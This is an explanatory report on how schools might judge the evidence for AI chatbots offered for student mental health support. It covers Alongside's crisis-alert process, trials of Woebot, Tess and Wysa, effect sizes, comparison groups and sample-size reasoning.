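# Evidence standards for LLM agents offered for student mental health support

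## Support agents in schools and the terms used to judge them

A support agent is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) that a school or university offers its students for emotional support. An LLM composes each reply anew by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some support agents also screen what students write for signs of danger and alert staff. Support agents appeal to schools partly because counsellors are scarce. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, cites an average of 385 students per US school counsellor, compared with the 250 recommended by the counsellors' association.

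Alongside, an American product for grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18), has students talk through everyday problems with Kiwi, a cartoon llama. Kiwi might suggest that a student who sleeps badly ask a parent about making the bedroom darker. If the student later reports that this made no difference, Kiwi suggests something else. Conversations end with a prompt to do a skill-building exercise. Government Technology's *Alongside Builds Mental Health App for Students by Students* describes an early version that opened each session with a notice that the conversation would stay confidential unless the student hinted at harming themselves or others.

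By May 2026, Alongside had reached more than 100,000 students in about 200 schools across 19 US states, according to *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment that the children's-technology nonprofit Common Sense Media carried out with psychiatrists at Stanford. That month TimelyCare (2026), a virtual-care company that serves nearly 500 campuses, announced that it had bought Alongside. In a June press release, *Loneliness Emerges as Top Concern for K-12 Students* (2026), TimelyCare reported that Alongside had provided 1 million student chats and 28,676 hours of support. If both figures cover the same use, the average chat lasted under two minutes.

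### From a message to an alert

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, 2025) describes how Alongside escalated concerns from students' messages to staff members' phones between January and June 2024. A machine-learning system screens everything the student types for mentions of self-harm, suicide, killing someone else, abuse or harassment. When it finds a possible match, the chatbot tells the student it has detected a risk of serious harm and asks whether that is right.

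A student who answers yes then chooses among four options: thoughts of hurting themselves, thoughts of hurting someone else, fear of being hurt, or worry about another person. The student then answers a set of questions about severity, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The chatbot directs the student to a crisis line such as 988 and helps write a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Meanwhile, the system emails and texts the worrying message and the student's answers to school staff, and posts them on a dashboard.

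If the student answers no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm. A frightened student who takes back what they said may therefore wait most of a day before an adult reads the chat. Students also filled in a distress questionnaire inside the app. If one reported thoughts of self-harm there, the software matched the user ID to a name and notified the school at once.

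Once an alert is sent, the response depends on the staff who receive it. Alongside requires its partner schools to name staff who will receive alerts at all hours, including holidays. KQED describes one alert sent to the Corsicana, Texas, school district during a Christmas break. Margie Boulware, a district administrator, saw it after ten minutes. By then the principal had already seen it and called, and the student had started the assessment. Boulware contacted the chief of police, and the student spoke to a counsellor that afternoon. This is a single case reported by a satisfied customer, and it went well because several people saw the alert on their phones. None of these steps would have begun if the screening system had missed the student's message.

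### Apps, scripts, agents and human coaches

Much of the published research concerns products other than support agents, which generate their replies. A self-help app delivers exercises or lessons, such as a breathing routine or a mood diary, without open conversation. A scripted chatbot converses, but its developers write every reply in advance, and the software picks one by following rules or matching the student's words. In other services, the AI never addresses the student.

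Sonar belongs to this last group. More than 25,000 young people in nine states can use it. Students text a human "Wellbeing Coach". Software suggests replies, summarises earlier conversations and flags risky ones, but a person sends every message. According to Sonar's slides, the coaches are contractors who work shifts around the clock after 40 to 60 hours of training. Common Sense Media reports that they have at least an undergraduate degree in psychology, social work or a similar field but are not licensed clinicians; a licensed team monitors the conversations and steps in when needed. In a crisis, the coach stays in the conversation while Sonar notifies the school and calls a parent or other emergency contact. If nobody answers, Sonar contacts the local authorities. The hospital Akron Children's offers the service to patients aged 13 and older and tells families on its page *Sonar Wellbeing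 Coaching for Teens* that it is neither therapy nor crisis care.

A coach who relies on a model's suggested replies can be hard to distinguish from an agent. A Sonar coach has about 15 active conversations on average and may have 30 or more within a busy hour. At that pace, coaches could start approving the suggested replies without much thought, a risk that Common Sense Media raises, and the student would then in effect be reading the model's words.

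### Why results belong to a version

A reviewer can read every reply a scripted chatbot is able to give, and a school that buys it next year can get the same replies that the trial participants got. A support agent has no fixed set of replies, because what it writes depends on the underlying model, the developer's standing instructions, everything the student has typed so far, and usually some chance in how the model picks its words. The same message can draw different replies on different days. A developer can also replace the model without changing the product's name, and the new model may handle a disclosure of self-harm better or worse than the old one.

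Alongside's founders set out to build a scripted chatbot but changed course when ChatGPT appeared. The version that Cohen evaluated in 2024, with students aged 10 to 18, had more than 120 chat modules that mixed rules with generated text. The generated text supplied validating statements, such as telling a lonely student that it must be hard. Alongside added modules and altered the interface during the evaluation. By 2025, KQED reported, the product used LLMs from OpenAI and other companies as well as Alongside's own models. One of Alongside's models now screens for crises, and staff retrain it by hand as slang changes. For example, they had to teach it that "KMS" stands for "kill myself". Cohen's results therefore describe an earlier version of the product that TimelyCare sells.

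Bad results for one product do not automatically apply to another either. Wysa, a maker of mental health chatbots, did poorly in Common Sense Media's tests. *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) quotes the Wysa chief executive's objection that the testers used the company's free app for adults, not the separate product it sells to schools for children and young people. The objection is partly fair, but the free app's terms allow users from age 13. By the same reasoning, a school can't count much of Wysa's published research as proof for the youth product, because that research followed particular groups of adults, such as people with chronic diseases.

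If a trial finds that a particular exercise helps anxious teenagers, that finding also partly supports using an agent that delivers the exercise, provided somebody has checked that the agent delivers it reliably. Safety findings are the least transferable, because they depend on exactly what the model writes to a student in trouble.

### How a trial measures benefit

A student who starts using an agent in a bad week will often feel better a month later, whatever the agent did. To separate the product's effect from the effect of time, researchers need a comparator, which is what people in a trial receive instead of the product. People on a waitlist get nothing until the trial ends. An active comparator takes similar time and attention, such as another chatbot, journaling, or therapy with a human. Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so that the keenest or most unwell students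 are not concentrated in one group. A pre-post study, such as Cohen's evaluation of Alongside, has no comparator and measures the same users before and after they use the product.

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Suppose that after eight weeks the students with the agent average 9 points on a depression scale, those without it average 10, and the standard deviation is 5. The effect size is (10 − 9) / 5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

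Suppose that 40 of the 100 students who got the agent never opened it after the first day. Leaving them out of the analysis would probably make the agent look more effective than it is, because students who keep using it tend to be more motivated or better suited to it. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all students in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the agent. This result is more useful to a school, which can offer an agent but cannot make students use it.

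The scores themselves come from short questionnaires that participants fill in, and on all of the following a higher score is worse.

- The PHQ-9 measures depression. It asks how often nine symptoms have bothered the person over the past two weeks, scores each from 0 to 3, and so runs from 0 to 27.
- The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and runs from 0 to 21. On both scales clinicians commonly take 10 as the threshold for at least moderate symptoms, and researchers developed both with adult patients.
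- The PHQ-2 and GAD-2 are two-question versions that run from 0 to 6. Cohen used these with the Alongside students.
- The YP-CORE measures general distress in young people. It has ten questions scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 40. Cohen counts a score of 14.1 or more as clinically elevated, and treats a change of at least 7.9 points as larger than measurement error would explain.

### Three claims that need different proof

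TimelyCare's purchase announcement promised evidence-based skill-building, help for students before their difficulties escalate, and detection of students at risk. It also described Alongside as meant for everyday support, not therapy or crisis care. This is a statement of intended use, the purpose a maker declares for a product, and it largely determines whether medical device law applies. TimelyCare's *Why district leaders need a framework for evaluating youth AI safety*, a page for school buyers, makes much the same promises. Buyers should assess each claim separately, because an agent could relieve symptoms without preventing problems or identifying students at risk.

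Symptom relief is the easiest outcome to test. Researchers recruit students who have symptoms, randomly assign them to groups, and compare questionnaire scores some weeks later. A trial with about 64 students in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations). It needs nearly 400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a small effect (0.2).

Showing that an agent prevents illness takes a much larger and longer trial. The students have to be mostly well at the start, and the researchers have to wait and count who becomes ill. If 10 in every 100 students would develop depression over a year and the agent cut this to 8, a trial with the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 3,200 students in each group, all followed for the year. It would need even more if it randomised whole schools, since students at the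 same school resemble each other. An eight-week fall in average distress is welcome, but it does not show that the agent prevents illness.

Measuring detection requires a different kind of study, in which independent assessors examine students the agent did not flag as well as those it did. They can then work out what share of the students in danger it caught and how many of its alerts were false. A seller cannot calculate the first figure from its own log, because the log has no entry for a student the system missed. Sonar's slides report a "100% crisis escalation success rate across hundreds of cases", which may well be accurate for the crises somebody noticed but excludes any others. Even a correct alert is useful only if it gets the student help sooner than the school would have otherwise. Ryan McBain, a health researcher at the RAND Corporation, told KQED that only randomised trials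 could settle whether a chatbot like Kiwi does better or worse than a human.

### Every student, or only some

Each claim's importance depends on who gets the agent. A school can offer it to every student (universal use) or to students who have symptoms or whom staff have identified as at risk (targeted use). American schools often call these Tier 1 and Tier 2, with a third tier for intensive individual help. TimelyCare sells Alongside as Tier 1 support, while Cohen sees a place for digital tools in Tiers 1 and 2.

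In universal use, most students have few symptoms to relieve. The Alongside users in Cohen's study initially averaged about 1.5 out of 6 on the two-question depression scale. That leaves little room for improvement, so even a product that helped a few students a lot might barely change the average. The case for universal use therefore depends mostly on prevention and detection, which are harder to prove than symptom relief. Relief is more likely to show in targeted use, but a comparator also matters more there, because people chosen for their high scores tend to return towards their usual level without help.

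Universal use also increases the number of rare failures. At a hypothetical rate of one harmful reply per 10,000 chats, a million chats would contain a hundred harmful replies, some of them sent to students who had no serious problem beforehand. A school may end up with both universal and targeted use. Corsicana, a district of 6,000 students, values Alongside for the students its counsellors rarely see, and has also used the app's mental health survey to learn how its students are doing. If staff act on individual answers to such a survey, a tool meant for everyone also becomes a way of choosing which students to target.

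## Trials of self-help apps and scripted chatbots

Well over a hundred randomised trials have tested self-help apps, mostly with adults, and nearly all of them measured symptom relief rather than prevention or detection. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that averaged the results of 176 trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It found average effect sizes of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 5 points, 0.28 is a difference of 1.4 points. This benefit is small, but a cheap app that helps many people a little may still be worth having.

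### Online programmes for children and adolescents

The evidence for minors is much thinner. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* (Dülsen and Baumeister, 2024) covers the literature up to June 2022 and includes 17 randomised trials in which the average age was 18 or below, with an overall average of 14. The trials had between 19 and 257 participants, and 15 of them tested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question gloomy or fearful thoughts and change the habits that sustain them. Participants typically worked through eight to twelve online modules.

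Dülsen and Baumeister pooled the results separately by condition and by comparator. In the table, a positive effect size favours the online programme. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, so if it includes zero, the programme may have had no effect.

| Programme for | Comparator | Trials | Participants | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
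|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Waitlist or usual care | 8 | 559 | 0.69 (0.45 to 0.94) |
| Anxiety | Active | 3 | 322 | 0.40 (−0.40 to 1.19) |
| Depression | Waitlist or usual care | 2 | 122 | 0.74 (−2.75 to 4.22) |
| Depression | Active | 4 | 466 | 0.53 (−0.12 to 1.17) |

Only the first result clearly differs from zero. The other three estimates are moderate in size but come from too few trials to be precise, so they don't show that the programmes fail. The anxiety result against active comparators is also hard to interpret because its three trials used different kinds of comparator. Two compared the programme with another activity or with supportive contact online. The third, by Spence and colleagues in Australia, compared it with CBT in a clinic for adolescents aged 12 to 18. After treatment, 34 per cent of the online group no longer had an anxiety diagnosis, against 30 per cent of the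 clinic group and 4 per cent of a waitlist group. Matching a therapist is a good result for an online programme, but it enters the pooled estimate as an effect close to zero.

These findings transfer poorly to a product that a school gives to every student. In 15 of the 17 trials, a human guided the young person through the programme, for example by commenting on homework, telephoning, or holding a weekly chat session. All but two trials required participants to have a diagnosis. Among trials that compared an anxiety programme with a waitlist or usual care, the effect was larger when participants started with moderate symptoms (0.85) than with low symptoms (0.49). The evidence therefore mainly supports targeted use, as guided treatment for young people with anxiety disorders.

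### Woebot and Tess with college students

Scripted chatbots seemed to offer some of that guidance without a human guide. Woebot, a chatbot that taught CBT in short daily conversations, followed a decision tree. It asked what was going on and how the user felt, then offered a matching lesson as a video or word game. At certain points, it interpreted typed answers to choose the next branch. Woebot told new users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

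*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested the chatbot Woebot with 70 students aged 18 to 28, recruited through social media at a US university. For two weeks, 34 students had access to Woebot, while the other 36 got a link to a free government ebook about depression at college. The Woebot students had about 12 conversations each. At the end, they averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, compared with 13.7 in the ebook group, an effect size of 0.44.

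The standard errors in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.6 points for that 2.5-point gap, so the true benefit could be anything from trivial to large. The groups finished with similar anxiety scores on the 21-point GAD-7, 17.4 for Woebot and 16.8 for the ebook, where higher is worse. Three-quarters of the students had started in the severe range for anxiety, which is surprising for volunteers who answered a flyer and makes it doubtful that they resembled the student body. The students also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. More of the ebook group failed to return final questionnaires, so Fitzpatrick and colleagues had to estimate more of that group's scores. At least one author was affiliated with Woebot Labs, the chatbot's maker.

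A year later, a near copy of the trial tested another chatbot, Tess, from the company X2AI. Tess drew on several kinds of therapy besides CBT and replied with statements that mental health professionals had reviewed. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, 2018) describes a trial of 75 students from 15 US universities, with an average age of 23. One group had Tess for two weeks with daily check-ins, a second had it for four weeks with less frequent check-ins, and a third got the same ebook as in the Woebot trial. Fulmer reported that both Tess groups had significantly better anxiety scores than the ebook group, but only the two-week group had significantly better depression scores.

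Some of the difference in depression could come from what was happening on campus, because Fulmer collected the two-week group's final scores after about two weeks and the ebook group's after about four. The ebook group also started with worse anxiety (9.5 on the GAD-7, against 6.7 and 7.5 in the other two groups), and its symptoms rose during the trial. Two authors worked for X2AI. The team registered the trial only retrospectively, and the journal's editors warned that this leaves authors free to change their outcome measures after the fact.

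In August 2026 the journal published *Correction* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2026), which withdrew an example of a sympathetic reply that the original paper had attributed to Tess. The same words appear in the 2017 paper as a reply from Woebot. The authors could not supply a genuine example because X2AI had gone out of business and the chat transcripts no longer existed, so nobody can now check what Tess wrote to the students. The correction does not change the symptom scores.

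Other trials give the depression finding some support. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots. In one, He and colleagues gave 148 Chinese college students either the chatbot XiaoE, an ebook or a general chatbot for a week, and XiaoE did best on depression. In another, Suharwardy and colleagues tested Woebot for six weeks with 192 women who had recently given birth. Compared with usual care, Woebot improved depression scores on the PHQ-9 but not on a questionnaire designed for new mothers, and it did not improve anxiety. Across the 14 studies, depression tends to fall in the short term, while the results for anxiety are mixed.

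### Woebot with teenagers

Woebot's maker also built a version for adolescents. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* (Nicol, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested it with patients aged 13 to 17 at primary care practices around St Louis during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers randomised 18 teenagers, ten to Woebot and eight to a waitlist, and later excluded one from the waitlist group as ineligible. All continued to receive their doctor's usual care, which included an antidepressant for 11 of the remaining 17.

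After four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 3.3 points with Woebot and by 2 points on the waitlist. Nicol and colleagues report an effect size of 0.98, which would be a large effect, but it compares only the final scores (6.8 and 12.9). The groups started at 10.1 and 14.9, so most of the final gap existed before anyone used the app. Dividing the 1.3-point difference in improvement by the standard deviation at the start gives about 0.25, and with 17 participants even that could easily be chance. Nicol and colleagues say that their pilot could not establish effectiveness. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites 0.98 as the size of the greater improvement in the Woebot group.

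A larger trial compared Woebot with a CBT skills group in 141 teenagers aged 13 to 17 who were seeking help at a children's hospital. According to a press release on Business Wire, 71 got the app and 70 joined the group, which a licensed clinician led by video. Access lasted four weeks, according to a conference poster from Woebot Health, the company behind the app. Woebot was reportedly non-inferior on depression, meaning that it did not do worse than the group by more than a set margin.

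That result is encouraging for a clinic with a long queue, but its value depends on how wide the margin was and whether the skills group itself helped. Hawke and colleagues, who include the trial in their review, note that its report gave no effect size. The trial also had no waitlist group, so any improvement in the two groups might have happened without either treatment.

A third trial would come closer to what a school needs to know. MedPath's registry entry *Digital Therapeutic vs Psychoeducation for Management of Mild to Moderate Depression* lists a completed Woebot trial with a target of 246 participants aged 16 and 17. It compared the app with educational material about depression over four weeks. The recent reviews of chatbots for young people do not include this trial.

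*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a report of a later trial, notes that the Woebot app is no longer on offer, so schools cannot buy it. X2AI has also closed. The trials of Woebot and Tess are therefore now mainly evidence about the approach of delivering short CBT lessons as a scripted conversation.

### Wysa on an NHS waiting list

Wysa is still on the market, but the reviews by Hawke and by Im and Woo contain no randomised trial of it with under-18s. The most informative trial enrolled adults waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) gave some of these patients the full version of the app, which had software to interpret users' messages and a predetermined library of content. Wysa was one of the authors'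 affiliations.

The researchers calculated that they needed 393 participants to detect a 2-point difference on the PHQ-9, which they regarded as clinically meaningful, and planned to recruit 480 to allow for losses. Delays in getting approval cut recruitment from seven months to four and a half. The team screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, of whom 99 consented. It randomised 76, assigning two to Wysa for every one to the comparator, and lost 30 before the final measurement. That left 46 people, 30 with Wysa and 16 without. They were aged 19 to 77, with an average age of 36.

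Over 12 weeks, the average depression score fell by 2.62 points in the Wysa group, from 11.9 to 9.3, and by 2.59 points in the comparison group, from 11.0 to 8.4. Anxiety fell by 2.3 points in the Wysa group and 3.7 points in the comparison group. The paper concludes that the study gives no evidence that Wysa treats depression, but notes that the small sample could have influenced the result.

The two nearly identical numbers do not prove that Wysa has no effect. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group finished 0.3 points worse on the PHQ-9, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. That interval includes both a 2-point benefit, which the researchers had set out to find, and a 2-point harm. To show that having Wysa is equivalent to not having it, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then find that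 the whole interval lies within that difference in either direction. If that difference were 2 points and scores varied as much as they did here, more than 100 people in each group would need to complete the trial.

The groups were also too small for randomisation to even out the differences between them. The Wysa patients had been waiting an average of 87 days, against 43 for the others, and seven of the 30 were in the service's severe or very severe categories, compared with none of the 16 others. Although the comparison group was nominally on a waitlist, patients in both groups had nearly six NHS therapy sessions on average during the trial. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa adds anything to therapy that has begun or is about to begin, not whether it helps a student who isn't seeing a counsellor.

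An earlier Wysa trial by MacNeill and colleagues, which Im and Woo include, had a more favourable result. Canadian adults with arthritis or diabetes who were given the app for four weeks had lower depression and anxiety than the comparison group. That trial was also small, with 68 participants. The two results are compatible because the interval in the NHS trial is so wide, and neither provides much evidence about how the app would affect a 14-year-old.

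### The pooled result for adolescents and young adults

Pooling such trials can make up for their small size, but not for their other faults. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, searched for randomised trials up to January 2025 and found 31, with 29,637 participants. Despite the "AI" in the title, most of the trials tested scripted chatbots. The chatbot followed rules in 18 trials and retrieved replies from a database in ten. Only three trials tested chatbots that generated text.

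The chatbots reduced depression (average effect size 0.43, across 17 trials), anxiety (0.37, across 18) and stress (0.41). Their effect on life satisfaction and well-being was smaller (0.12), and Feng and colleagues found no significant effect on positive mood. Effects on overall distress were larger in people who already had symptoms or a diagnosis than in the general population, which again suggests that targeted use has better support than universal use. The chatbots showed no significant benefit over active comparators.

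An effect of 0.43 is about 2 points on the PHQ-9, more than the average for self-help apps. However, the trials' results varied far more than chance would explain, so their average may not apply to any particular chatbot. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 trials at high risk of bias, often because participants scored their own symptoms or many dropped out. They graded the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, and warned that the true effect could be smaller if negative trials went unpublished.

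"Adolescents" in the title also overstates how much the trials cover that age group. The review defined its population as people aged 15 to 39, and it accepted any trial in which the average age, or more than half of the participants, fell within that range. The trials included women after childbirth, adults with attention deficit disorder and people with irritable bowel syndrome.

At least two of the 31 trials enrolled minors. These were Nicol's pilot and a trial by Matheson and colleagues, which tested a body image chatbot with Brazilian adolescents. A third, by Haug and colleagues, recruited apprentices for an addiction prevention programme, and some of them may have been under 18. Neither of the last two contributed to the pooled depression result. Of the 17 trials that did, only Nicol's was clearly confined to minors, and it included 17 teenagers. The pooled figure of 0.43 is therefore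 in practice an estimate for adults, most of them young.

### Three months and beyond

A school that buys a chatbot usually wants it to help for at least a school year, but the typical trial lasted between two and eight weeks. Fifteen of the trials in Feng's review measured participants again two weeks to six months after the programme, but their outcomes and intervals differed too much for the reviewers to pool them. Dülsen and Baumeister had planned to compare results before six months, between six and twelve months, and after a year, but they did not have enough trials.

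Individual trials provide only limited evidence. Im and Woo list two with a follow-up of three months or more, both in adults and both testing products quite different from a general support chatbot. Mason and colleagues sent CBT exercises by text message to 103 young American adults with depression for eight weeks, then followed them for another three months. They reported a fairly large effect on depression, of about 0.76, but Im and Woo do not say which time point this refers to. In South Korea, Shin and colleagues gave 98 adults with insomnia a CBT programme for sleep and followed them for four months. Sleep improved a great deal, but depression and anxiety did not differ significantly.

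The Woebot and Wysa trials described here have no results beyond 12 weeks. In the NHS trial, Wysa showed no advantage at that point. Among the teenagers in Nicol's pilot who started with a depression diagnosis and at least moderate symptoms, one of the two given Woebot was in remission at 12 weeks, compared with one of the five on the waitlist.

The design of the trials partly explains the gap. Once people on the waitlist get the product, as they could after 12 weeks in Nicol's pilot, the trial no longer has a comparison group. Lasting benefit is easier to test against support that people can keep using for a year, such as the school's usual counselling, but such a trial costs more and must retain its participants for much longer.

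## How the comparison group changes the result

The chatbots in the review by Feng and colleagues reduced depression with an average effect size of 0.43, but showed no significant benefit over active comparators. Both findings can be true of the same product because an effect size depends on what the comparison group does during the trial as well as on the product.

Suppose a support agent's users improve by 4 points in eight weeks on a depression scale with a standard deviation of 5. Over the same period, people who keep a journal improve by 3 points and people on a waitlist by 1. The agent's effect size is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 against the waitlist and (4 − 3) / 5 = 0.2 against the journal. A seller or a sceptic can therefore report the same improvement as a medium or a small effect by choosing the comparison group.

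### What each comparator cancels out

Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, distinguish five sources of improvement during treatment. One is the treatment's techniques, and another is everything else that comes with being treated, such as attention, support and the expectation of getting better. The other three are recovery without help, a return towards their usual level among people who joined the trial at their worst, and outside events, such as the end of exams.

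When researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, the effects of anything both groups experienced cancel out. Every comparator in the table cancels out recovery over time, provided random assignment has made the groups similar, but the comparators differ in what else they cancel out.

| Comparator | Also cancels out | What can still favour the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Effects of filling in questionnaires | Expectation, attention, time on the phone, writing about feelings, the agent's replies |
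| Information, such as an ebook | Some of the expectation of help | Attention, time on the phone, writing about feelings, the agent's replies |
| Sham app that people take for a treatment | Expectation, time on the phone | Writing about feelings, the agent's replies |
| Journaling app | Time on the phone, writing about feelings, some expectation | The agent's replies, extra faith in AI |
| Simple chatbot | Time on the phone, writing about feelings, getting an answer | Better replies, therapeutic techniques |

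The split in the worked example is plausible. Tong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of face-to-face supportive therapy for depression, in which Cuijpers and colleagues attributed nearly a third of the improvement to natural recovery and nearly half to general factors such as attention and expectation. That leaves about a fifth for the therapy's specific techniques.

If students would get 3 of the agent's 4 points of improvement from keeping a journal, a school could get most of the benefit from paper notebooks, which cost very little and can't send a student a harmful reply. The comparison group therefore matters even if a school reasonably doesn't care why its students feel better.

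### Improvement while waiting

Tong and colleagues pooled the comparison groups from 107 trials of digital treatments for depression, which included 11,803 adults with an average age of 38. The adults' depression scores fell by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, by 0.55 at 9 to 24 weeks, and by 0.81 at 25 to 48 weeks. On a scale with a standard deviation of 5, a fall of 0.81 standard deviations is about 4 points, so a pre-post study could find an improvement that large over a school year even if the product did nothing.

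Some people in these groups did receive help. The largest improvement, 0.95 at 25 to 48 weeks, was among people receiving usual care, which can include medication or therapy. People on waitlists improved by 0.29 in the short term.

Being on a waitlist may slow recovery. In a meta-analysis that Tong and colleagues discuss, Furukawa and colleagues found that people on waitlists did worse than people who got no treatment and expected none. They called the waitlist a possible "nocebo", the harmful counterpart of a placebo. Someone who has been promised an app in eight weeks may put off looking for other help or feel let down by the wait. If the waitlisted people in the worked example would have improved by 2 points outside the trial, instead of the 1 point they improved on the waitlist, the agent's true advantage over no treatment is 0.4, and comparing it with a waitlist inflates that advantage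 to 0.6.

Tong and colleagues argue that the improvement of 0.29 refutes this suspicion. It shows that people on waitlists don't get worse on average, but they could still be recovering more slowly than they otherwise would. Furukawa's evidence is also indirect, because the waitlisted and untreated people came from different trials and may have differed in other ways. A trial that randomised people between a waitlist and no treatment would settle whether being on a waitlist slows recovery.

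### The digital placebo

In *The digital placebo effect* (2016), Torous and Firth named the benefit people may get from a health app for reasons other than its therapeutic content. A user may feel better because they expect the app to work, feel looked after when it checks in, or are glad of something to do on a bad evening.

A 2017 meta-analysis of 18 studies with 3,400 participants found that apps reduced depressive symptoms more when researchers compared them with a waitlist than with an active comparator, such as an app unrelated to mental health (Psychiatric News, 2017). The researchers took this to mean that some of the improvement came from using a device at all. That is plausible, but trials with different comparators also tend to differ in their participants, length and quality, which could produce part of the gap.

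Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021) tried to create the expectation directly. In their experiment, reported in *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo*, 132 healthy students in Basel played a two-minute video on their phones every day for 20 days. The video showed plain green one day and supposedly contained a sound too soft to hear the next. The researchers told some students that such stimuli act on a brain region involved in unpleasant emotions. Some also received invented feedback, said to be based on selfies, that their mood and stress had improved.

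Students' belief in the programme fell over the 20 days. It fell least among those who had received both kinds of persuasion and, unexpectedly, among those who had received neither. Expectation is evidently hard to control, even with deception. The analysis measured belief, not symptoms, so it doesn't show how much believing in an app improves mood.

However, a sham can be convincing. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (2025), all but one participant believed the sham app was a real treatment, and participants' depression did not change significantly. A sham support agent would be harder to build because it would have to chat as fluently as the real one while leaving out whatever the researchers think helps, and a friendly chat may itself help. It would also need to respond safely to a student in danger.

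Comparison groups can also receive techniques that work. *Identifying what works in mental health apps* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) analysed 169 app trials whose participants were 34 years old on average. Of the 167 comparison groups, 103 were on a waitlist, received usual care or got nothing, but 35 included education about mental health and 21 had people track their own moods or behaviour. Across all the groups, those whose programme included journaling improved more on depression, by 0.38 standard deviations, or 0.27 after the researchers removed outliers. Programmes with journaling often had other components, so journaling may not explain the whole difference. Still, journaling is probably useful, so an agent that beats it by 0.2 standard deviations has achieved a better result than it might appear.

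### Why a smaller gap needs a larger trial

The choice of comparator also determines how many participants a trial needs. For a difference in averages between two equal groups, a common approximation is:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect size. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and the 2 accounts for chance error in both group averages. That error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

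In the worked example, the comparison with the waitlist needs 15.7 / 0.36, or about 44 people per group, and the comparison with journaling needs 15.7 / 0.04, or about 392. These numbers count only people who complete the trial, so researchers have to recruit more. A small company that can afford only 100 participants therefore has a practical reason to choose a waitlist, besides the more flattering result.

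If the company compared its agent with journaling anyway, using 44 people per group, it would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the real difference. It would most likely report "no significant difference", which readers could easily mistake for proof that the agent is no better than journaling.

### Woebot against ELIZA

The same problem affects the best-known attempt to test a therapy chatbot against stronger alternatives. In *Can robots do therapy?* (2023), Laura Eltahawy and colleagues compared Woebot with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates empathy by rephrasing what the user types. A third group used Daylio, a journaling app, and a fourth read educational material about depression. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports the trial's main numbers.

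The researchers recruited 120 college and graduate students through Facebook, aged 18 to 29, who described themselves as anxious or depressed. After two weeks, participants had improved on average, and in the main analysis the researchers found no differences between the four groups in depression, anxiety, or positive or negative mood.

A secondary analysis examined each group separately. Users of ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, improved significantly on all four measures, the Daylio users on depression and negative mood, the Woebot users on anxiety only, and the readers on none. This ranking means little. Which changes reach significance in groups this small depends largely on chance, and the direct comparison between groups found no difference.

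The analysis included only 65 of the 120 recruits: 18 with Woebot, 18 with ELIZA, 15 with Daylio and 14 with the reading material. By the formula above, a comparison of two groups of 18 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.93 or more, larger than almost any in this field. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had found an advantage of 0.44 for Woebot over an ebook. With 18 Woebot users and 14 readers, the newer trial had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an advantage of that size. The people who dropped out of the chatbot groups may also have differed from those who dropped out of the reading group. The trial therefore does not establish that ELIZA works as well as Woebot, though nobody has shown convincingly that Woebot works better.

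Eltahawy and colleagues argue that companies should stop using comparisons against no treatment to market clinical services. They want a chatbot to do at least as well as existing psychotherapy before anyone offers it as effective. That is the right test for a product sold as a substitute for a therapist, but it is stricter than necessary for one sold as everyday support, such as Alongside, where the realistic alternatives are a notebook, a leaflet or another chatbot.

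### Pooled effects by comparator

More trials could in principle make up for these small samples. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for chatbot trials with university students up to August 2026 and pooled the results separately for each type of comparison group in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*. In the table, a positive effect size favours the chatbot under test.

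| Outcome | Comparator | Trials | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Waitlist or low-intensity | 3 | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) |
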